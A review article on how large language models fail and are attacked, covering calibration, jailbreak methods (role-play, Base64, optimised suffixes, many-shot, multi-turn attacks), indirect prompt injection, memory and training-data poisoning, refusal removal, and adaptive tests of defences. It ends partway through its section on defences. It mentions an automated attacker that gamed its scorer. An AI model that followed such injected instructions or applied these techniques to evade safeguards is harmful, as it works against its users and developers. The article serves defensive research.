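# Attacks, defences and uncertainty guarantees for large language models

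## How language models fail, by accident and by attack

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding assistants and many search tools. The models sometimes give wrong answers to ordinary questions, and people can also use carefully worded prompts to make them do things their developers tried to prevent. Two lines of research deal with these failures. Researchers in adversarial machine learning look for attacks on models and defences against them, while those who study uncertainty look for ways to state how likely a given output is to be right. One family of uncertainty methods, conformal prediction, produces a set of answers instead of a single one, with a stated probability that the set contains the true answer.

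### Tokens, training and agents

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Ordinary software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A page-long answer takes several hundred of these rounds. The same question can get different answers because of the randomness.

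Developers produce the model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run it over enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to give a higher probability to the token that came next. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that the model therefore continues a text plausibly and does not retrieve verified facts, so a fluent, confident answer can be wrong.

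Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that mistakes of this sort would remain even if the training text contained no errors. A model can learn spelling because its patterns recur constantly, but a private person's birthday follows no pattern. If the date never appears in the training text, the model has nothing to generalise from, yet it may still produce one. Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give a mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Developers who select models by these scores therefore favour models that guess.

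After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a common procedure in which developers train the model on ideal answers written by people, then ask people to compare several of the model's own answers. A separate model learns to predict those preferences, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with this second model. Part of this work is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Refusal training makes the model unlikely to comply, but it does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier, and attackers try to recover the abilities that fine-tuning has only suppressed.

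A company that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt, which comes before the user's messages and describes the model's role and limits. The model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any attached document as a single sequence of tokens. NIST traces many weaknesses to this shared channel for instructions and data, which lets text meant as data act as an instruction. Database software has had a similar flaw for decades.

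The flaw matters more in agents, which are programs where the model's output triggers actions through tools, such as searching a mailbox or running code. The results go back into the model's input, the model produces the next step, and this repeats until the task ends. An agent that sorts e-mail has to read whatever strangers send. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how an attacker can write a message that looks like ordinary mail but contains instructions, which the agent may carry out with whatever access its user gave it.

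### Reliability, calibration and robustness

A model is reliable if it consistently gives correct answers. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is correct, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. A model is adversarially robust if it still behaves as intended when someone chooses the input to make it fail.

Accuracy alone does not capture the consistency part. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure it by running each task several times, taking the share of successes p, and computing (2p − 1)². The score is 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one on which it succeeds half the time. Take two agents with the same 50% accuracy. If one of them succeeds every time on half the tasks and never on the rest, it scores 1, and its users can learn which tasks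 to keep away from it. If the other succeeds half the time on every task, it scores 0 and nobody can plan around it. (Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, with calibration as one component, and leave attacks out.)

A model can be reliable, well calibrated or robust without being the other two. A chatbot that answers 95% of factual questions correctly, run after run, but always reports 60% confidence is reliable but badly calibrated. It may also lack robustness. NIST cites an attack on chatbots that refuse a request in plain English but answer the same request when the attacker draws the forbidden word in keyboard characters.

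A model can be perfectly calibrated and still usually wrong. In the birthday example, a model with no information about a person could give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the date that the software picks will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The example is relevant to real models because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, pre-training pushes them towards a form of calibration. A model can also be robust to attack without answering any user's question. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a defence can trivially make a model safe by having it refuse every request.

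Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. Someone who finds the other 100 questions and asks only those will get a wrong answer every time, still with 90% confidence. The guarantee of conformal prediction has a similar limit. It assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of old and new examples carries no information, and an attacker who picks the new examples can violate this assumption.

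### Threat models and attacker access

Testing robustness requires a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and change. For example, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) assumes an attacker who can send any text to the model, read the replies and try again, but cannot see the weights, the training data or the system prompt. The attacker wants to get harmful content from a model trained to avoid producing it. The defender may filter inputs and outputs or change the system prompt, but may not alter the weights. A defence that works against this attacker could fail against one who has read the system prompt.

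NIST groups attackers by whether they want to disrupt a service, turn it against its purpose, extract private information or get help that the developer has forbidden. A jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, usually serves the last of these aims. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material a model reads, so that it acts for the attacker instead of its user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose intentions the attacker overrides, the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. An attacker can inject a prompt without ever talking to the model, by controlling a web page or document that it will read.

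What the attacker can see matters as much as what they want, and Nasr and colleagues set out three levels of access.

An attacker with full access to the weights (the "white-box" setting) can read the model's internal states and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. Researchers also use it as a deliberately pessimistic test of systems whose weights are secret, because an attacker who knows less should not do better, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

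An attacker who can't see a model's weights but can query it for output probabilities can learn even from a refusal. If rewording a request raises the probability of a compliant opening from 0.001% to 0.01%, the model still refuses, but the attacker can see that the rewording helped and build on it.

When a model returns only text, an attacker may be unable to tell a near miss from a hopeless try. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) describes text-only access as the hardest setting for attackers and an increasingly common one. They need a substitute signal to guide their search, such as a second model's grade for each reply. Text-only access protects models less than it seems to, though, because an attacker can prepare an input on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one, where it sometimes works too.

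A threat model should also specify the attacker's budget. Nasr and colleagues assume a large one because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They grant that some real protections, such as those in cryptography, rely entirely on the amount of computation needed to break them, but that amount is far more than a cluster of graphics processors can do in a day. A company worried about casual misuse may reasonably care about attackers with smaller budgets.

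Threat models and attack success are harder to define for language models than for earlier systems. In research on image classifiers, a threat model could limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and an attack succeeded if it produced a wrong label. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers on language models may usually send any text, and that "harmful" is a matter of judgement. The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or of attacked tasks in which the attacker's goal is reached, therefore depends on who judges. Many researchers use another language model as the judge. Some of these judges count every reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a useless one, and an attack can fool the judge along with the target. A defence that uses the same judge as a filter automatically scores perfectly, because it blocks every reply the judge would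 count as a success.

### Why an average error rate does not describe security

An accuracy test measures how often a model fails on a particular mix of questions. The result is a fair estimate of the failure rate for people who ask the same mix of questions, but an attacker's inputs don't come from that mix. If one phrasing in a million makes a model fail, a million ordinary requests will produce about one failure, while an attacker who finds that phrasing can send it repeatedly.

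Persistence helps even an attacker who cannot search cleverly. Suppose an attack on a particular target succeeds 1% of the time, and the tries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single try fails with probability 0.99, and k tries all fail with probability 0.99^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^k.

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in 100 tries and about 95% in 300. If a defence cuts the success rate per try to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries to reach 63%. To keep an attacker's chance below 1% over 300 tries, the defender must cut the rate per try to below about 1 in 30,000. This is why CAISI advises testing an attack over many attempts wherever real attackers could easily repeat it.

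Treating attempts as independent is a simplification that can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. A provider may suspend an account after ten suspicious requests, which cuts the series short. An attacker may also learn from each refusal, making the fiftieth attempt much more likely to succeed than the first.

The 1% must also be the success rate on the specific target, not an average over many targets. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time on half of all forbidden requests and never on the other half. The average is 1%, so the formula would give a 95% chance of success after 300 tries. But the attacker would get almost all of the vulnerable requests and none of the rest, so the overall success rate cannot exceed 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) treats the general case, in which the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially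 on any one problem, but an average over problems of very different difficulty can improve much more slowly, along a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates for repeated jailbreak attempts follow a clean power law, but this disagreement is about the shape of the averaged curve and doesn't affect the calculation for a single target.

Averages also combine harms of very different severity. CAISI contrasts a hijacked agent that sends an innocuous e-mail with one that sends out a user's files, deletes the originals and demands a ransom. A low success rate on the ransom task is not reassuring if a single success would be disastrous. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score for much the same reason.

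Rando and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, the more relaxed view that several imperfect safeguards in a row might be secure enough in practice. This view is most plausible where each failed attempt leaves the attacker worse off, or where the defender only needs to reduce the amount of abuse. A low average attack success rate offers little protection against an attacker who can retry without loss and needs to succeed only once.

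### Kinds of evidence

A failed attack does not show that no attack exists, since the searcher may simply have missed it. Researchers therefore draw on several kinds of evidence, for different questions:

- Laboratory demonstrations: can this attack work at all, on these models and under this threat model?
- Tests with adapting attackers: does a defence hold when someone designs the attack against it, instead of replaying a fixed list of old ones?
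- Paid red-teaming, in which a developer or a public body pays people to attack a system: how much skill and time does it take to get past the safeguards of a commercial product?
- Observation of real attacks: what do attackers outside the laboratory try, and what do they gain?
- Proofs: what must hold in every case that satisfies the stated assumptions?
- Benchmark experiments: on questions with known answers, how closely does a method's stated probability match how often it is right?

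## Attacks shown in the laboratory

An attacker can interfere with a language model through the prompt, through outside material that the model reads, or during training. Anyone with an account can attack through the prompt. Planting text on a web page requires no account, but the attacker has to wait for a model to read it. Attacking during training requires a way to alter the training data or a copy of the weights, but it changes the model itself.

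### Role-play, framing and disguise

The simplest jailbreaks reword a forbidden request or set it in a story. The user may ask the model to play a character who follows no rules, then make the request to that character. Or the user may claim a respectable purpose, such as research or teaching. Users shared prompts like these on social media soon after ChatGPT came out.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave two explanations of why such prompts work. They call one "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a user makes a harmful request and tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. That instruction looks harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. A refusal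 is then very unlikely, because one rarely follows a cheerful agreement in the pre-training data, and the model answers the request.

The other explanation, "mismatched generalisation", is that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. A large model learns from the internet to read Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits, but its refusal training probably contains few or no Base64 requests. The model can therefore understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it. Ciphers, translation and unusual output formats can have the same effect.

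Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using only the chat interface. Their main test set had 32 requests adapted from the developers' own red-teaming, and they labelled the replies by hand, counting any on-topic answer as a success. GPT-4 answered 3% of the unmodified requests and Claude answered none. Telling GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable opening raised its rate to 22%, while telling it to begin with a neutral greeting raised it to only 6%. Forbidding the usual words of refusal gave 25%, and reversing those rules gave 0%. These comparisons fit the idea of competing objectives, although 22% and 6% of 32 requests are only seven answers and two.

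The Base64 attack worked on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. It hardly ever worked on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not follow the encoded text. A more capable model can therefore be vulnerable to attacks that fail on a weaker one. Wei and colleagues argue that scaling alone will not solve either problem.

Attacks that combined several techniques worked much better than single techniques. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the 32 original requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On a further 317 requests that Wei and colleagues had not looked at while designing their attacks, it succeeded on 93% and 87% respectively. For each of the original requests, at least one of 28 methods worked on each model. Training against one style of attack helped only with that style. Claude seems to have been trained against role-play, and a popular role-play prompt that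 worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 worked on none with Claude. Claude refused even a harmless request presented as role-play, but the combined attacks still worked on it.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect how GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were trained, so they inferred both explanations from the models' behaviour alone. Both models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the two ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalisation, hypothesising that a combination of techniques can defeat a model that resists each one alone.

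### Optimised strings

Writing jailbreaks by hand takes ingenuity. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the work for attackers who have a model's weights. Their method leaves the forbidden request as it is and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that usually looks like nonsense. It searches for the suffix that makes a compliant opening as probable as possible. If x is the request, s the suffix and y the opening, the search minimises

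L(s) = −log p(y | x, s),

where p(y | x, s) is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given everything before it. The opening agrees to the request and repeats its subject. Without the repetition, the search might settle on a suffix that makes the model cheerfully agree to do something else.

Text is hard to optimise because tokens are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace one token with another. Zou and colleagues handle this in two stages. First, they use gradients to pick the 256 most promising replacement tokens for each of the suffix's 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible changes. Because the gradients only approximate the effect of each change, the program then draws 512 changes at random, runs the model on each one and keeps the best. It repeats both stages from the new suffix, testing 256,000 candidates over 500 steps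 (500 × 512).

A suffix optimised on 25 forbidden requests at once also worked on 98% of 100 new ones with Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more heavily to refuse. The best earlier method worked on 35% with the Llama model.

The suffixes also transferred to closed models. Zou and colleagues optimised several on open-weight models and tried them on 388 requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% on Claude 1 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Without a suffix, none of these models answered more than 8% of the requests. Zou and colleagues suspect that the GPT models were vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open-weight models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs and would therefore resemble it. They also found that the suffixes transferred less well if the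 search ran too long, because they became too specific to the models they were optimised on.

### Rewriting by a second model and gradual attacks

An attacker who sees only a model's text, without its weights or output probabilities, can use another language model to search for jailbreaks. In PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, an attacking model writes a jailbreak prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. The resulting prompts are in ordinary prose.

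Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues introduced in 2024, spreads the attack over a conversation. It begins with innocent questions on a related subject and moves towards the forbidden one. Each message asks for only slightly more than the model has already given, so no single message has to look like a forbidden request.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues combined the two approaches in *X-Teaming*. One model plans several conversations, each with its own persona and pretext, and a second carries them out. A third scores every reply from 1 (refusal or irrelevance) to 5 (full compliance), and if the score drops, another component rewrites the last message. The attack succeeds if any reply in any conversation scores 5. The table gives attack success rates from Rahman and colleagues' comparison, as percentages of requests from the HarmBench test set.

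| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix (Zou and colleagues) | 12.5 | 3.0 | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 39.0 | 3.0 | 18.7 | 36.0 |
| Gradual conversation (Crescendo) | 46.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Planned conversations (X-Teaming) | 94.3 | 67.9 | 85.5 | 84.9 |

Both single-message methods almost always failed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Crescendo succeeded half the time. Developers had evidently made much more progress against harmful requests sent in one message than against those spread over several.

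The table does not compare the methods at equal effort. X-Teaming normally had ten plans of up to seven turns for each request. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it had 50 plans of up to ten turns, or up to 500 turns before any rewriting. With the same limits, it reached a 96.2% success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model many people considered nearly immune to single-message attacks.

The 94.3% success rate also depends on scoring by GPT-4o, which agreed with HarmBench's own classifier 84.5% of the time. The attack uses the same scores to guide its search, so some of its successes may be replies that GPT-4o judged successful but that gave a user nothing harmful. The rate could remain high after correcting for this, but the evidence doesn't support reporting it to a tenth of a percentage point.

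Every model in this comparison dates from early 2025 or before, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for the frontier models of late 2026, whose developers have had time to train on conversations of this kind.

### Many-shot prompts

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. If a prompt contains several English sentences with French translations, the model will probably translate the next sentence too. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used this ability to attack refusal training. They filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, then added the real question at the end. The attacker needs the programming interface, because ordinary chat products don't let users insert an invented history.

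The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples, but it worked consistently with 256. Anil and colleagues compared five models, including GPT-4, and found that about 128 examples were enough to make all of them give malevolent answers on a personality test. The examples did not have to match the final question, provided they were varied. Examples from every harmful category except deception could still elicit deceptive answers, while examples about discrimination alone could not. An attacker seeking dangerous knowledge therefore doesn't need to start with samples of it.

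The success of the attack grows in a regular way. Let P be the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after n examples. Averaged over requests, it follows

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K.

C sets how hard the attack is with few examples, α sets how quickly more examples help, and K sets a limit that no number of examples can pass. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With 4 examples the right-hand side is 4, so the probability is e^(−4), or about 2%. It rises to about 14% with 16 examples, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256.

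The formula also shows why more refusal training did not stop the attack. Ordinary fine-tuning raised C, which made the attack harder at the start, but did not reduce α. In the example, doubling C means that the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability, which is still possible if the model accepts long prompts. A developer could shorten the permitted prompt, but that would make the model less useful to people who work with long documents. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger values of α, so they picked up the harmful pattern faster, just as they learned harmless tasks faster. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on ordinary question-answering tests. If the same mechanism produces both curves, it may be difficult to suppress the attack without damaging a useful ability.

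*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from another developer. The power law is better established than any particular number of examples needed for a jailbreak, which depends on the model and its training.

### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023. An attacker puts instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it may follow them because it receives instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker only needs to publish something that an agent will read.

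Most injections last only as long as the session, but an attacker can make one last longer by targeting the memory in which many agents now store a user's preferences and useful facts. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports a proof of concept by Forcepoint, a security company, involving a travel assistant that searches the web. The attacker builds a plausible page of booking advice that contains text human visitors cannot see. When the assistant looks at the page, a separate program strips out the formatting and passes on all the words, including the hidden text, which the assistant saves as a trusted fact. When the user later asks for travel advice, the assistant retrieves the hidden text from memory and recommends the attacker's fake company.

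The delay makes the attack hard to trace, since the bad recommendation may come months after the visit and nothing in the user's current request looks suspicious. But ITPro gives no success rate and does not name the model. The attack also works only if the page ranks high enough for the agent to visit it, the agent stores the text, and the agent later retrieves it for a relevant question. If each of these happened half the time, independently of the others, the attack would work on one try in eight. Forcepoint has shown that the steps can work together, but that is a weaker result than a success rate measured on a product that people use.

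### Poisoned training data

Much pre-training text comes from the public web, which an attacker can use to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. The model behaves normally on other prompts, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The group, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500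 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure during training.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

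The researchers repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. More training on clean text weakened this backdoor slowly and unevenly. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples.

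One person could create a few hundred web pages, so the result removes one reason to think that size protects a model. It does not show that someone could plant a dangerous backdoor in a frontier model through the web. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and the pre-training attacks only made models produce gibberish or German. The backdoor that led to harmful answers came from poisoned fine-tuning data, which is harder for outsiders to reach than the web. The poisoned pages would also have to get past the developer's filtering, and the backdoor would have to survive all later training.

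### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

Someone who has a model's weights can train its refusals away. Earlier methods usually needed a set of harmful questions with harmful answers. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, removed refusals with a single prompt and no example answer.

One attack uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, a technique that developers commonly use to make models more helpful and better behaved. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. To remove refusals, the attacker changes the scoring to favour answers that carry out the request directly and in detail over cautious ones. Over many rounds, the model becomes less likely to refuse.

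Microsoft (2026) reports that its researchers weakened refusal in 15 open-weight models from six developers, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, by training them on a single prompt. The prompt asked for a fake news article that might cause panic, which is mild compared with most of what these models refuse. Yet after this training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied more often in every category of SorryBench, a test set of requests that a model should refuse. Refusal seems to be partly one general habit, so weakening it for one kind of request also weakens it for others.

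Weight orthogonalisation also removes refusals, but without further training. It finds a direction in the model's internal states that is associated with refusing, then edits the weights so that they can no longer write to that direction. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with jailbreak-tuning, a form of harmful fine-tuning, on six models. Weight orthogonalisation cut refusals by 74.4% in models trained to follow instructions and by 29.3% in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Jailbreak-tuning cut them by 62.3% and 45.3%. The reasoning models had refused less often to begin with, so their smaller drops do not mean that they were safer. Neither method was better overall, since each did more damage on three of the six models.

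These are the most recent models in the laboratory results here, and they offer little resistance. A capable user can switch off refusal training in an open-weight model. This finding does not apply to someone who can only send messages to a closed model, and Microsoft says that alignment meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments. It warns companies that adapt open models for their own products that small amounts of further training can shift safety behaviour while leaving the model as useful as before. These companies could miss the change if they test only the model's usefulness.

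### From a demonstration to a success rate

A single success is enough to show that an attack exists and to refute the claim that a model will never do something. It also helps developers find the weakness. Success rates are harder to interpret because they depend on choices that differ between studies.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) scored attacks with a rule from Zou and colleagues, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of stock phrases, mostly apologies and refusals. The rule counts useless replies as successes, as some model judges do. It also counts detailed harmful instructions as a failure if they mention that the activity is illegal. Wei and colleagues avoided that mistake by reading the replies themselves, but they did not grade whether the answers were accurate or useful.

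The number of attempts behind each "success" also varies. Zou and colleagues tested PaLM-2 by drawing eight replies to each prompt and counting the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. If each reply independently had a 12.6% chance of being harmful, this rule would raise the success rate from 12.6% for a single reply to about 66%.

Even a well-measured success rate applies only to requests that researchers chose, on a model they could query freely, often without the filters and account checks of a commercial service. How often an attack succeeds in practice also depends on how many people try it, how skilled and patient they are, and whether the provider notices. Researchers can't observe these factors in a laboratory. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time on a test set can do much more harm than one that succeeds 90% of the time if thousands of people automate the first and nobody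 uses the second.

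## Defences tested by attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence they propose by running a collection of old attacks against it. This is a static test, because the attacks stay the same whatever the defence does. It takes few resources and is easy to repeat. But an attacker whose first message fails can write a different one, and an attacker who knows how the defence works can tailor the message to it. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the particular defence being tested.

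Fixed lists have another weakness, because an attack written for one model often fails on another. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) took 62 attacks that had each beaten Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and replayed each one three times against all three models. The attacks worked in 67% of replays against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one may therefore get a low success rate mainly because the attacks were written for a different model.

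Over the past decade, variants of simple, known attacks broke one published image-classifier defence after another, and researchers in that field learned to distrust static tests. Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model defences are now tested less well than image defences were ten years ago.

### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences to find out how much the usual tests had missed. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The study came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It used four forms of attack, all built on the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores how the defended system responds to each, selects the most promising, and changes how it generates the next batch. The loop repeats until an attack works or the budget runs out.

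The gradient-based attack is the suffix search of Zou and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence because they think gradient attacks on text are still unreliable.

In the reinforcement-learning form, a language model without safety training writes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, up to five times in a session. After 32 sessions on the same target, the program adjusts the attacking model's weights to favour attacks that scored well. The attacking model also receives the part of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works.

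The search form keeps a pool of past attempts and doesn't change the attacking model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites a few attempts at a time, and another model grades each result from 1 to 10, since a pass or fail grade wouldn't show progress. The program groups the attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best one in each group, so that versions of one successful idea don't fill the pool. It may query the defended system up to 800 times per task.

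The last form used more than 500 people, who took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text that the organisers inserted into material an agent would read, then watched the agent's reasoning and actions. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep refining an attack after it first worked.

An automated attacker may learn to raise its score without achieving anything. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. This earned a high score but gave no information about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand.

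### Defences written into the prompt

The simplest defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside material and tells the model which part to attend to. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model still follows it.

Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles work such as e-mail, chat and travel bookings, and some of what it reads contains planted instructions. They used 80 tasks and counted an attack as successful if the agent followed the planted instructions. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded on as few as 1% of the tasks, while the search attack succeeded on at least 95% with most of the models tested.

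Both defences are designed for injections that distract the model from the user's request. The successful attacks instead presented the attacker's task as a step needed to complete that request, such as a security check before the agent could open a file. Repeating the request does not help, because the model already appears to be working on it.

The 1% was also a poor measure of Spotlighting, because it came from a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded on 28% of tasks with Spotlighting and 30% without. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found a similarly small effect on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Five fixed attacks succeeded on an average of 29% of tasks with Spotlighting and 33% without.

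Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) defends against jailbreaks by adding text to the prompt that makes the model refuse a set of known and automatically generated attacks. Its developers use gradients to find this text. On the HarmBench test set, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO on 98% of requests and the gradient attack on 96%. One successful attack set the request in a spy thriller. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these three prompting defences and those that worked without them.

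### Training on known attacks

Developers can also train the model itself on examples of attacks, hoping it will learn to resist new ones. StruQ trains a model to give its normal answer even when the data it reads contains an injection. MetaSecAlign shows the model pairs of answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection, and trains it to prefer the first. Circuit Breakers applies similar training to jailbreaks.

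AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried against StruQ, and on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers. It usually worked by imitating system-level instructions. In one example, the planted text claimed that the software receiving the answer needed the attacker's chosen word on the first line.

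A similar failure happened earlier in image classification, where training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection against new attacks. Models became meaningfully robust only when researchers optimised new attacks against them throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate model or rule that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags. Developers can add one without changing the main model. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is proprietary. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search attack succeeded on 90% of tasks against Protect AI, 94% against PromptGuard, 90% against Model Armor and 71% against PIGuard. The attacker could see each detector's decision and confidence score, which helped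 guide the search.

Many successful injections read like ordinary office notes. One told the agent that a new company policy required it to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain temporary file. A real company might have such a rule, so nothing in that sentence marks it as an attack. A stricter detector would catch more of these notes but also flag more harmless ones, and the false positive rates were already high. Without any attack, the agent completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks with no detector and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

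A detector's score on a static test depends heavily on which attacks the test includes. When He and colleagues used PromptGuard to screen documents for Qwen3-4B, an attack that imitates the markers between turns of a conversation succeeded on 0.2% of tasks, while another fixed attack succeeded on 31%. Under the first attack, the agent completed only 16% of users' tasks with PromptGuard, compared with 32% without it, because PromptGuard discards the whole document when it flags one.

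Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a larger defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. This argument is reasonable for a company that mainly faces people copying old prompts from the internet, but much weaker when an attacker has time and a specific target.

### Hidden checks

Some defences rely on a test that the attacker doesn't know about. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead, so the system blocks the text. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks.

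To get past Data Sentinel, an attacker has to pass this check and also make the main model do the wrong task. Nasr and colleagues tried to make a model meant to judge a text's sentiment classify it as spam or not spam instead. They also tried the reverse. The redirected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. One successful attack described sentiment as a clue to whether a text was spam. This redefined the task without telling the model to abandon it, so the attack didn't look like a takeover.

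MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the material the agent has read. Summarising should not require sending an e-mail, so if both runs try to send the same one, the instruction to send it probably came from the material, not the user.

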